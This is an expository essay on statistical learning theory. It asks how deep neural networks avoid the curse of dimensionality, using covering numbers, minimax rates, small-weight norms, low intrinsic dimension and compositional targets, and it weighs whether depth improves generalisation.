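# How deep neural networks escape the curse of dimensionality, and whether deeper networks generalise better

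## The curse of dimensionality and what a generalization bound says

The curse of dimensionality is that the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Richard Bellman coined the phrase for a problem of volume, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) illustrates with a grid. On the unit interval, 100 evenly spaced points keep neighbours within 0.01 of each other. The same spacing in a five-dimensional cube takes 10^10 points. Deep neural networks learn to sort colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels well from tens of thousands of examples, even though each picture has 3,072 input variables and, by this arithmetic, nobody could collect enough pictures to train them.

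The simplest kind of neural network repeats two steps. It multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Depth is the number of weight layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. A shallow network has depth 2, with one hidden layer between input and output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the error on the training examples.

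The questions are how such networks learn from so few examples and whether their many layers are the reason. Research on both relies on a few definitions from statistics.

### Training error, test error and the gap

Suppose an unknown function f* maps inputs x, which have d coordinates, to outputs y, perhaps with random noise added. The learner sees n examples (x, y), drawn independently from one distribution, and picks a function f from a class F, such as all networks of a certain depth and width. A loss measures the error of each prediction; for regression it is usually the squared difference between f(x) and y. The training error, Train(f), is the average loss over the n examples. The test error, Test(f), is the expected loss on a new draw from the same distribution. With squared loss, the noise adds the same constant to every function's test error, so the rates below omit that constant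 and describe only the mean squared distance between f and f*.

The generalization gap is Test(f) − Train(f). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that this gap is sometimes called the "generalization error", while *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) uses that phrase for the test error itself. "This network generalises better" can therefore mean that its gap is smaller or that its test error is lower, and a network can have one without the other. An untrained network does about equally badly on old and new examples, so it has a tiny gap but a high test error. A network with training error 0.01 and test error 0.08 has a larger gap than one with training error 0.20 and test error 0.22 (0.07 against 0.02), but it is the better one to use because its test error is lower. The gap equals the test error only when the training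 error is zero.

Test error has several causes, and a few lines of algebra separate them. Write g for the function in F with the lowest test error, and f̂ for the function that training delivers. Then

Test(f̂) − Test(f*) = [Test(g) − Test(f*)] + [Train(f̂) − Train(g)] + [Test(f̂) − Train(f̂)] + [Train(g) − Test(g)].

The term Test(g) − Test(f*) is the approximation error, which arises because the class may contain nothing close to the target. Train(f̂) − Train(g) is at most the optimization error, the amount by which training missed the lowest training error available in F. The remaining two brackets exist only because the sample is finite, and together they make up the estimation error. Zhao (2026) makes the same split in *From Approximation to Emergence* and warns that a theorem about one of these errors tells us nothing about the others. For instance, a proof that a good network exists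 doesn't show whether gradient steps find it.

### From a measure of complexity to a bound on the gap

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the test error, or the gap between training and test error, with high probability over the draw of the training sample. The simplest bound applies to a single function fixed before seeing the data. Its training error is an average of n independent losses. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of the gap exceeding t is at most exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 examples, the gap stays below about 0.015 with 99% probability. This bound doesn't depend on the number of input variables, so checking one function takes no more examples in high dimensions than in low ones. The difficulty comes entirely from using the data to choose among many functions.

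For N functions the probabilities of failure add up, at worst, to N·exp(−2nt²). Set that equal to δ, the risk one will accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N functions has

gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Because the bound holds for all N candidates at once, it holds for the one that training selects. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so a million candidates raise the 0.015 only to 0.030.

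Network classes are infinite if the weights are real numbers, so we measure their size with covering numbers. Take the distance between two functions to be the largest difference between their values anywhere. The covering number N(ε) of a class is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it, and the metric entropy is the logarithm of that number. The same definitions apply to sets of points. Ten balls of radius 0.1 cover the interval from −1 to 1, with centres at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. A cube with d such sides needs 10^d balls if distance is the largest coordinate difference, so its entropy in base 2 is about 3.3d bits. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) explains that bits are the natural unit because the entropy is the length of the message that identifies a member of the set to within ε. It also bounds the covering number of the class of functions 1 − e^(−θx)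 on the unit interval, where θ is between 0 and 1. These functions are curved, but the class has only one parameter, so at most 1/(2ε) + 2 balls cover it, or 52 at ε = 0.01.

To get a bound, replace each function by the centre of its ball. If the loss is the absolute error, this moves the training error and the test error by at most ε each, so

gap ≤ 2ε + √( (ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Rademacher complexity is a sharper tool for the same job. Attach to each training input x₁, …, xₙ a random sign σᵢ, plus or minus one with equal chance, and ask how well the class can match the signs:

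Rad(F) = expected value, over the signs, of the maximum over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

A class with one function has Rademacher complexity zero, because a fixed function's average correlation with random signs is zero. A class that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the sample has complexity one, the highest possible for functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Linear functions w·x, with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most r, are an example between these extremes. The best choice of w points along Σ σᵢxᵢ, where the σᵢ are the random signs. The average length of this sum is at most r√n, so the complexity is at most Br/√n. This bound also does not depend on the dimension d, here because the length of the weight vector is limited.

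The link to the gap goes through an imaginary second sample of n examples. The test error is the expected average loss on that second sample, so the largest gap in the class is at most, in expectation, the largest difference between the averages on the two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples changes nothing in distribution, so one may multiply the i-th difference by a random sign. Pull the two samples apart again and two copies of the Rademacher complexity remain. For losses between 0 and 1 the standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F has

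gap ≤ 2·Rad(losses of F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal version without the factor 2. A weakness of all bounds of this type is that they cover the whole class, so the trained network's actual gap may be far below the bound.

### Counting the Lipschitz functions

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant is 3 for 3x and 10 for sin(10x), even though sin(10x) stays between −1 and 1. Limiting this constant to at most L is about the mildest way to assume that similar inputs have similar outputs. How many functions on the d-dimensional unit cube satisfy this limit?

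For an upper estimate, we can divide the cube into (L/ε)^d cells of side ε/L. The function varies by at most ε within a cell, so one rounded value per cell describes it to within a small multiple of ε. Neighbouring values can differ by only a few rounding steps, so each cell adds a bounded number of choices, and the whole description takes on the order of (L/ε)^d bits. Zhao calls this kind of construction a lookup table.

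No description can do essentially better. We can cut the cube into cells of side 4ε/L and put a pyramid in each, falling with slope L from a height of 2ε at the centre to zero at the cell's edge. Each pyramid can point up or down independently of the others. The resulting functions all have Lipschitz constant L, and any two of them differ by 4ε somewhere, so no ball of radius ε can hold both. There are (L/4ε)^d cells and therefore 2^((L/4ε)^d) such functions, so the entropy is at least (L/4ε)^d bits. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) uses the same construction, with "hat" functions at separated points, to show that the Lipschitz functions on a space have exponentially larger entropy than the space itself. For the cube, the entropy of the functions grows exponentially with d, while the entropy of the points grows only in proportion to d.

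If L = 1 and ε = 1/40, there are ten cells along each axis. The learner must then determine 100 signs in two dimensions and 10^10 in ten dimensions. An example in one cell gives no information about the sign in any other.

The difficulty shown by the pyramids remains even if the learner chooses its examples well, as Krieg and Ullrich (2026) show in *Approximation of Functions*. Suppose the learner receives noiseless values of the target at any n points it chooses, and the target is the distance from x to the nearest of those points. This function and its negative both have Lipschitz constant 1 and are zero at every sampled point. The learner cannot tell them apart, so its average error on at least one of them is at least the average size of the function. That average cannot be small unless n is enormous, because small cubes around the n sample points would otherwise fill little of the volume.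 An average error of ε, for any ε below 1/8, takes at least (1/(8ε))^d values. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, explain that knowing similar inputs have similar outputs is little use when the closest training point is typically very far away.

### The minimax rate

More smoothness helps, at least in the exponent. For functions with s bounded derivatives the entropy grows like (1/ε)^(d/s) in place of (1/ε)^d; *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) gives the matching count of well-separated functions. A rough argument turns this into a rate. In noisy data, n examples supply on the order of nε² bits for telling apart functions at distance ε. Naming the right one takes (1/ε)^(d/s) bits. Setting the two equal and solving for the squared error gives

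ε² = n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the optimal rate (he stated it for the error before squaring). It is called the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate at which any method's worst error over all targets in the class can fall as n grows. Reaching a squared error of E therefore takes about E^(−(1+d/2s)) examples. The table shows this number with all constants set to one.

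| Inputs d | Derivatives s | Squared error falls as | Examples for error 0.1 | Examples for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) | about 30 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 | n^(−1/6) | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 100 | 1 | n^(−1/51) | 10^51 | 10^102 |
| 100 | 10 | n^(−1/6) | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 100 | 100 | n^(−2/3) | about 30 | 1,000 |

This formula depends only on the ratio of d to s, so it gives the same value for a function of 100 inputs with 100 derivatives as for a function of one input with one derivative.

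The individual entries may be far off, because the missing constants depend on d. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023) points out that entropy arguments for a fixed dimension give no constants that hold uniformly as the dimension grows. Krieg and Ullrich's guarantee for Lipschitz functions shows how much this can matter. At d = 100 and a squared error of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1), it requires about 5 billion exact values, far below 10^102, but at a typical error of 0.01 it requires more than 10^109.

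The last row of the table may be too optimistic. Krieg and Ullrich cite a proof that even for infinitely smooth functions with every partial derivative at most 1, approximating the function at every point of the cube takes at least 2^(d/2) values when d is even, or about 10^15 at d = 100. For mean squared error over a related class, the known lower bound is only 16 values at d = 100, though it still grows exponentially. Under other definitions of "infinitely smooth", the curse does not occur. Krieg and Ullrich think classical smoothness is usually the wrong assumption for high dimensions and that assumptions about structure work better.

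The rate is more reliable than any entry in the table. With s = 1 and d = 100, halving the squared error takes 2^51 (roughly 2 × 10^15) times as much data, whatever the constant in front. Error falls much faster on real tasks. Jacot and colleagues quote a measured rate of about n^(−0.095) for the loss of large language models, at which halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data. That is still slow, but people do collect that much more data. The formula can also give very slow rates when d is well below 100. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) notes that the rate stops going to zero once the dimension grows as fast as log n, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

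### Where an escape can come from

Stone's rate applies to every method, including a perfectly trained deep network, so no choice of architecture or optimizer can beat it over the whole class of smooth targets. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) concludes that the only way around the rate is to assume more about the structure of the target. But the rate also assumes that the data are spread over all d dimensions, so another way around it is to assume more about where the inputs lie.

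Another approach is to bound the gap directly. There are at most 2^(32 million) networks with a million 32-bit weights, so the finite-class bound keeps the gap below 0.1 once n reaches about 1.1 billion, whatever the number of inputs. But the pyramid functions in ten dimensions needed 10^10 bits, and these networks have only 3.2 × 10^7. Some Lipschitz target therefore lies further than 1/40 from every network in the class. The exponential dependence on dimension now appears in the approximation error instead of the estimation error. Danhofer and colleagues distinguish two forms of the curse, needing exponentially many parameters and needing exponentially many examples, and an explanation of why networks succeed has to address both.

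Every escape from the curse of dimensionality restricts the target functions or the data. The main candidates are targets that a network with small weights can represent, inputs that lie near a low-dimensional surface, and targets composed of functions of few variables. Real problems presumably satisfy some such restriction, or nobody could learn them. But a statistician who knows the restriction can build it into a classical method and get the faster rate, so the restriction alone doesn't give networks an advantage. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks* claims that neural networks adapt to low-dimensional structure that nobody specified in advance. A network helps against the curse only to the extent that it does this.

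Whether depth helps is a separate question from whether a network escapes the curse of dimensionality. A shallow network that adapts to low-dimensional data escapes it without depth, and extra layers might lower the test error on problems where the curse does not arise. An argument for depth must identify a restriction on the problem to which deep networks adapt and shallow ones do not, and then give evidence that training finds the adapted network. It must also specify whether depth improves the test error or the gap between training and test error. Minimax theorems concern the test error, while most generalization bounds for deep networks concern the gap. An extra layer that widens the gap can still lower the test error if it reduces the training error by more.

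## Restrictions that help without depth: small weights and low-dimensional data

Two of the ways to avoid the curse of dimensionality, small weights and low-dimensional inputs, don't rely on many layers. They achieve a good deal on their own, so an argument for depth has to show that deeper networks do better.

### The F1 norm

Take inputs x of length at most 1 and a shallow ReLU network with m hidden units:

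f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Doubling w₁ and b₁ while halving a₁ leaves the function unchanged. We can therefore scale every pair (wⱼ, bⱼ) to length 1 and adjust the output weights aⱼ to compensate. The total |a₁| + … + |aₘ| then measures how much weight the network uses. A function usually has many such representations, including some with infinitely many units, where the sum becomes an integral. The function's F1 norm, written γ below, is the smallest total among them. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, worked out what this norm implies for learning.

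There is also a geometric description. The functions with norm at most 1 are the weighted averages of single units and their negatives, together with the limits of such averages. This set is the convex hull of the single units. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, define the Barron norm as the factor by which one must inflate the hull before it contains f, which for ReLU units is essentially the F1 norm again. (The "spectral" Barron norm is a relative that adds up the sizes of a function's Fourier components, weighted by a power of their frequency.)

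The norm limits the weights, not the number of units. A network with a million units has norm at most 1 if each output weight is one millionth. Ordinary weight decay, the training penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes towards a small F1 norm. If a unit has output weight a and inner weights of length ℓ, rescaling it can reduce a² + ℓ² to a minimum of 2|a|ℓ. With the best scaling, the penalty on a shallow ReLU network is therefore twice its total weight, provided the penalty also covers the offsets bⱼ.

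### Why the number of inputs drops out

Suppose f has norm γ. Draw a unit at random, choosing unit j with probability |aⱼ|/γ, and multiply its output by γ and by the sign of aⱼ. The expected result is f(x). The average of m independent draws is itself a shallow network with m units. Its expected value is still f(x), and its variance is one m-th of the variance of a single draw. No unit's output exceeds √2, because (w, b) has length 1 and (x, 1) has length at most √2. Hence

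expected squared error ≤ 2γ²/m.

At least one draw does as well as the average, so a network this good exists. The calculation doesn't involve the dimension d, so with γ = 5, a network of 5,000 units reaches a squared error of 0.01 whether the input has ten coordinates or ten thousand. Andrew Barron proved the best-known early bound of this kind in 1993. Bach gets the same 1/m rate without randomness by adding one unit at a time, each time choosing the unit that correlates best with the remaining error.

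This settles the approximation error. The estimation error follows from the Rademacher complexity. The correlation of f with any one set of random signs is linear in f, and a linear quantity on a convex hull is largest at a corner, which here is a single unit. So all the networks of norm γ, whatever their width, match random signs at most γ times as well as one unit does. One ReLU unit does no better than a linear function, up to a constant, so the dimension-free 1/√n bound for linear functions carries over. Bach's bound for the expected value of the largest gap in the class is

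4Gγ/√n,

where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the prediction. With γ = 5 and G = 1, a sample of 40,000 keeps the expected gap to 0.1, even for an infinitely wide network.

A wide network has a large norm even before training, because its many random initial weights add up. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore measure how far each hidden unit's weights move during training, multiplied by the size of its output weight. In their bound on the generalisation gap, the width enters the term containing this measure only through a logarithm. They trained shallow networks to tell 1 from 7 in MNIST's handwritten digits, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10's small photographs. The widest MNIST network had 2^18 hidden units and over 200 million weights, for 13,007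 training images. With a loss that cannot exceed 1, their bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds they computed did. Staying below 1 is a weak test on tasks this easy. The bound also covers only the gap and does not show which targets such networks can fit.

### Which targets have a small norm

A target that depends on one direction of the input has the form g(u·x), where u is a vector of length 1. Each ReLU unit adds one kink to a straight line, and the second derivative of g measures how fast the slope changes. We can therefore build g from kinks with a total weight of about the integral of |g″| from −1 to 1 (up to a factor of √2, plus the weight for a straight line). For g(t) = sin(10t), the integral is about 123, whether x has one coordinate or 3,072, because every unit points along u. Similarly, a function of k directions needs only as much weight as it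 would in k dimensions.

Bach used these norms to prove guarantees for a learning method that picks the shallow network with the lowest training error subject to a limit on the F1 norm. The method isn't given the relevant directions. The table shows his bounds on the excess test error, which is the amount by which the method's test error exceeds that of the best function of the stated form. The factor √d appears because an input's length grows with its number of coordinates. The last column omits logarithms.

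| Target | Bound on excess test error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/(d+3)) · log n | 2^(d+3) times as much |
| Linear function plus a constant | √d · n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Sum of m ReLU units | m√d · n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Sum of m functions of one direction each | m√d · n^(−1/4) · log n | 16 times |
| Function of k unknown directions | √d · n^(−1/(k+3)) · log n | 2^(k+3) times |

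If a function depends on only three directions among 100 inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. For an arbitrary Lipschitz function of the same inputs, it takes 2^103 times as much. Keeping the weights small doesn't help with such functions, because a network that comes within ε of one may need a norm of order ε^(−(d+1)/2). At d = 100, halving ε multiplies that norm by more than 10^15, and the required sample grows with the square of the norm. A sufficiently smooth function is guaranteed a finite norm, but Bach's condition is that all derivatives up to order (d+3)/2 exist and are bounded. For a colour picture with 3,072 inputs, that means derivatives up to order 1,538. Bach considers this another instance of the curse.

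The savings also depend on training the hidden layer. If we draw the hidden weights at random, freeze them and train only the output weights, a network with very many units becomes a kernel method, which is a linear fit on a fixed set of features. The relevant norm is then Bach's F2 norm, which squares the density of output weight over the possible units before summing it. Concentrating the weight on one unit does not increase the F1 norm but makes the F2 norm infinite, so a single ReLU unit has F1 norm at most 1 and in general lies outside the F2 space. For targets that depend on one direction, Bach's bound for the kernel method is n^(−1/(d+3)), the same as for targets with no structure.

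Bach's guarantees assume that the learner finds the best network within the norm limit. For both ReLU and threshold units, choosing the best unit to add is NP-hard in the worst case, and so is choosing one within a constant factor of the best. Bach looked for a polynomial-time relaxation that would keep the good sample-size guarantees but didn't find one.

### Inputs near a low-dimensional set

The counting arguments behind the curse require an example in nearly every cell of the cube. If the inputs occupy a thin set, most cells are empty and the learner can ignore them. The Minkowski dimension measures how thin a set is, using the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover it. If that number grows like ε^(−q) as ε shrinks, the set has dimension q. A smooth curve needs on the order of 1/ε boxes and a surface 1/ε², so their dimensions are 1 and 2. The dimension need not be a whole number, and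 the Koch curve, a fractal in the plane, has dimension of about 1.26.

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that for targets with s derivatives a ReLU network can reach a squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s+q)),

up to a factor of log² n. This is Stone's minimax rate with the dimension q of the data in place of the number of inputs d. They also proved that no method can do better over all inputs of dimension q, apart from the logarithms. Their network covers the data with small boxes and imitates a Taylor polynomial of the target in each. Since only about ε^(−q) boxes of side ε contain any data, the number of weights grows with q and not with d.

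The theorem has limitations that the rate doesn't reflect. It sets the size of the network according to q and s, so in practice someone has to tune the size on held-out data. It also assumes that training finds the global minimum. It bounds the constant in the number of weights only by an expression with a factor of d^q, which is polynomial in d, but for d = 1,024 and q = 26 that factor alone is about 10^78. The network in the proof isn't shallow either. Its depth doesn't grow with the sample size, but the permitted number of layers includes a term 6d.

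*Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds* covers a closely related case where the inputs lie on a manifold, a smooth curved surface of any dimension.

That 2019 paper notes that neither manifold dimension nor Minkowski dimension implies the other in general. Nakada and Imaizumi show that in the ordinary case of a compact manifold made of finitely many smooth patches, the Minkowski dimension is no higher than the manifold dimension. Real inputs presumably lie near such a manifold rather than exactly on it. Cloninger and Klock (2020) allow for this by assuming that the target depends only on the input's projection onto the manifold.

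Nakada and Imaizumi estimated the dimension of real images by applying three standard estimators to 30,000 images from each of two datasets. The last two columns show how many times more data it takes to halve the squared error, given these estimates and the rate above.

| Images | Estimator | Estimated q | Data factor, s = 1 | Data factor, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 pixels | Maximum likelihood | 13.1 | 190 | 19 |
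| MNIST | Simplex skewness | 29.4 | 53,000 | 330 |
| MNIST | Local principal components | 37 | 740,000 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 pixels | Local principal components | 9 | 45 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum likelihood | 25.8 | 16,000 | 180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simplex skewness | 28.0 | 33,000 | 260 |

If q were the number of pixels and s were 1, the factors would be 2^393 and 2^513. Low intrinsic dimension removes most of the problem, but the estimates of it are too rough to predict a learning curve. Local principal components gives handwritten digits four times the dimension of photographs, while maximum likelihood gives them half, so the two methods differ even on which dataset is simpler.

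Experiments that vary the dimension support the general claim better than the exact formula. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) checked its dimension estimators on images from generative networks, where the number of random inputs caps the true dimension. Classifiers trained on real and synthetic data needed more examples as the intrinsic dimension rose, while the number of pixels had little effect. Nakada and Imaizumi added Gaussian noise of up to 100 dimensions to MNIST and trained on 100 to 500 images. With n training images, test error fell as n^(−0.20) without the noise and as n^(−0.16) with all 100 dimensions. The noise slowed the improvement, as predicted, but by much less than the formula gives for 100 extra dimensions, perhaps because the noise was weak.

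Older methods also adapt to low-dimensional data. Nearest-neighbour regression predicts from the closest training examples, and n points spread over a q-dimensional set have neighbours at a distance of about n^(−1/q), regardless of the number of input coordinates. Nakada and Imaizumi cite proofs that nearest-neighbour regression, kernel smoothing and Gaussian-process regression all reach rates determined by the intrinsic dimension. Those proofs assume a smooth manifold or data spread fairly evenly over the set, whereas the network theorem also covers fractals. In a simulation with five inputs and at most 300 examples, on a set with sharp corners, networks had lower test error than nearest neighbours and kernel smoothing. This is a modest advantage for networks, and depth cannot explain the rate on manifolds, since methods without layers reach the same rate there.

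### Counting bits instead of parameters

Mao and Xu doubt that the dimension-free rates for small-weight networks come from any strength of the networks themselves. Because computers store weights with finite precision, Mao and Xu measure a method by the number of bits B it uses rather than its number of weights. The best possible worst-case error is then the smallest radius at which 2^B balls cover the target class, which is determined by the metric entropy of the class.

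Compare two classes by this measure. A Sobolev ball contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s are bounded in mean square, and its best error with B bits is of order B^(−s/d). For the Barron ball of ReLU networks, the functions with Barron norm at most 1, the best error is of order

B^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

The two exponents are equal when s = (d+3)/2, the number of derivatives in Bach's condition for a finite norm. At d = 100, halving the error takes 3.8 times the bits in the Barron ball and 2^100 times the bits in the Sobolev ball with s = 1. But the Sobolev ball with s = 51.5 is as small as the Barron ball, and polynomials approximate it at the same rate in bits, up to logarithms. Mao and Xu conclude that dimension-free rates come from the small size of the target class, not from the architecture. The size of the class also explains the rate in sample size. If n examples provide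 about nε² bits, as in the rough derivation of Stone's rate, the Barron ball and the Sobolev ball with s = (d+3)/2 both allow a squared error of about n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), which is close to n^(−1/2) for large d.

Deep networks seem to do better still for a given number of parameters, but they do so by storing more bits in each one. On a Sobolev ball, classical methods with N parameters reach an error of N^(−s/d), while a deep ReLU network of fixed width, whose depth grows in proportion to N, reaches N^(−2s/d). No method that stores B bits can beat an error of B^(−s/d), so the network must contain on the order of N² bits, or N bits per weight. A network with a million weights would need about a million bits per weight, constants aside, where ordinary hardware uses 16 or 32. Mao and Xu allow even more for the construction they analyse, N² bits per weight, because its weights may be exponentially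 large in the depth and rounding errors multiply from layer to layer. The guaranteed error is then B^(−2s/(3d)), a slower rate than polynomials achieve. They don't claim that this is the best a deep network can do, but even a perfect construction would only match the limit B^(−s/d).

Their most extreme example is θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number. It can approximate any continuous function on the unit interval as closely as one likes by adjusting its three parameters, whose digits hold all the information about that function.

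The argument about bits is correct, but it compares each method on a class of functions that suits that method. Two classes can have the same entropy and contain very different functions. Each non-empty subset of the d coordinates defines a wave √2·cos(2πt), where t is the sum of the coordinates in the subset. On the unit cube, these 2^d − 1 waves are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. Each wave varies along only one direction and completes at most d periods, so at d = 100 a shallow network can closely approximate any one of them with about a thousand units.

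Suppose we fix N features in advance, such as polynomials or random ReLU units, and fit only their coefficients. If the features are scaled to be uncorrelated with mean square 1, the squared correlations of any one feature with all the waves add up to at most 1. The N features therefore capture, on average, at most a fraction N/(2^d − 1) of a wave's mean square. Capturing half of it at d = 100 takes 2^99 features, although 100 bits are enough to identify a wave. The waves have such large high-order derivatives that they fit in the Sobolev ball with 51.5 derivatives only when scaled down almost to zero. Barron's 1993 paper compared networks with fixed features in this way.

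The advantage that remains after the bit count is the ability to choose features from the data, which networks share with other learners. An exhaustive search, for example, could try all 2^100 (about 10^30) waves and keep the one with the lowest training error. For losses between 0 and 1, the finite-class bound keeps the gap between training and expected loss below 0.1 with 99% probability once there are about 3,700 examples. But trying that many candidates would take too much computation. A network that learns its hidden weights by gradient steps would have to find the right direction with far less, and none of the theorems on small norms or low-dimensional data shows that it does.

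## Targets built from functions of few variables

The most widely held argument for depth is that the functions people want to learn are compositions, which feed the outputs of simple functions into further simple functions. If each of these parts reads only a few variables, none of them suffers from the curse of dimensionality, and a deep network can imitate the computation one part at a time. A compositional target with eight inputs might have the form

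f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) ).

A target function can be built as a binary tree of simpler functions, each taking two variables. With d inputs, where d is a power of two, the tree has d − 1 of these functions on log₂ d levels. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, suggest that such structure is plausible in vision and language, since objects consist of parts and sentences consist of words.

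### Approximating a tree

Suppose every part of the tree has s bounded derivatives. Poggio, Mhaskar and their co-authors proved that a deep network with the same tree shape comes within ε of the target everywhere if it has about

(d − 1) · ε^(−2/s)

units. To do the same for every function of d variables with s derivatives, a shallow network needs about ε^(−d/s) units. A version for ReLU networks and Lipschitz functions has the same exponents with s = 1. For 64 inputs, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 6,300 units for the deep network and 10^64 for the shallow one, constants aside.

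The proof replaces each part with a small shallow network accurate to ε, then bounds how the errors accumulate up the tree. If every part has Lipschitz constant L, errors in its two inputs change its output by at most L times the larger error. The total error in a six-level tree is then at most ε(1 + L + … + L⁵), which is 6ε for L = 1 but 364ε for L = 3. This factor is not explicit in the theorem, which includes it in a constant.

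The figure of 10^64 applies to arbitrary functions of 64 variables, not to trees, and shallow networks handle some compositions well. For example, a sum of 64 one-variable functions is a tree of additions, and Bach's bounds for learning such sums with shallow networks don't grow exponentially with d. Proving that depth is necessary requires a compositional function that no shallow network of moderate size can approximate. Poggio and colleagues give a class of compositions on which the worst error of shallow networks with N units is at least about 2^(−N/(d−1)), while deep networks reach N^(−4/d). But as N grows, the lower bound for shallow networks falls far below the upper bound for deep ones, so these two bounds don't establish a gap. Telgarsky and, separately, Eldan and Shamir did prove exponential gaps for particular functions.

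The theorem also requires the network's connections to include those of the target, so depth alone is not enough. Poggio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10. Two were convolutional networks of depth 5, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below. One used the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks normally do, and the other did not. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks of depth 2 and depth 5, in which each unit takes input from the whole layer below. The local connections mattered more than the reuse of weights.

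### The hardest part sets the rate

These results count units. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, counted examples. Their motivation was technical systems that engineers assemble from modules. On the lowest level of their model, a function reads t weighted sums of the inputs. Each higher level adds up several functions, each of which reads t outputs from the level below. If all the functions have s derivatives, the network with the lowest training error, in a class whose layout matches the target, has a squared test error of order

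n^(−2s/(2s+t)),

up to a factor of log³ n. This is Stone's minimax rate with t in place of d. No method can improve on it by more than the logarithms, since the model includes every smooth function of just t of the inputs.

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, let the parts differ from level to level. Number the levels from 1, which reads the inputs, to k, which produces the output. The parts on level i read at most tᵢ variables and have smoothness sᵢ, which may be a fraction. The square root has smoothness 1/2, for example, because a change of 0.01 in its argument can change its value by 0.1. A rough function of this kind magnifies small errors from the levels below it, so Schmidt-Hieber defines an effective smoothness

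sᵢ* = sᵢ · min(sᵢ₊₁, 1) · … · min(s_k, 1).

Rough later levels lower the effective smoothness, while very smooth ones leave it unchanged. The squared test error then falls, up to logarithms, at the slowest of the rates

n^(−2sᵢ*/(2sᵢ*+tᵢ)), for i = 1, …, k.

One example is a Lipschitz function of two variables followed by a square root. The Lipschitz function, at level 1, has t = 2 and an effective smoothness of 1/2, which gives the rate n^(−1/3). The square root has t = 1 and smoothness 1/2, which gives n^(−1/2). The whole function has the slower of these two rates, n^(−1/3).

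Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower bound for compositions in which no part reads more variables than each earlier stage supplies. The proof puts small bumps in the hardest part, much like the pyramids in the Lipschitz argument. The stages before that part pass their inputs on unchanged, and the stages after it only take a power of its output, so the bumps reach the final output.

The upper bound comes from balancing two errors. As in Nakada and Imaizumi's construction, a ReLU network approximates a Taylor polynomial in each of N cells, which here divide the domain of a single part. If the part has t variables and smoothness s, a network with about N nonzero weights (up to a logarithmic factor) approximates it with an error of about N^(−s/t). Polynomials require multiplication, which ReLU units don't perform directly, but xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. A deep ReLU network can approximate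 each square with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of layers, so about log n layers are enough.

Schmidt-Hieber stacks the networks for all the parts and gets a squared approximation error of about N^(−2s*/t). The covering number of networks with N nonzero weights gives an estimation error of about N/n, multiplied by the number of layers and some logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the two errors are equal when N = n^(t/(2s*+t)), which gives the rate n^(−2s*/(2s*+t)).

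This theorem is about test error and applies even to badly trained networks. If a network's training error exceeds the lowest possible value by more than the rate, its test error is of the same order as that excess.

### Sixty-four inputs in pairs

Suppose the target is a tree of Lipschitz functions that combines 64 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on for six levels. Every level has t = 2 and an effective smoothness of 1, so the squared error falls at the rate n^(−1/2). For an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 64 variables, the rate is n^(−1/33). If we ignore constants, reaching a squared error of 0.1 takes about 100 examples for the tree and 10^33 for the arbitrary function. Reaching 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples for the tree and 10^66 for the arbitrary function.

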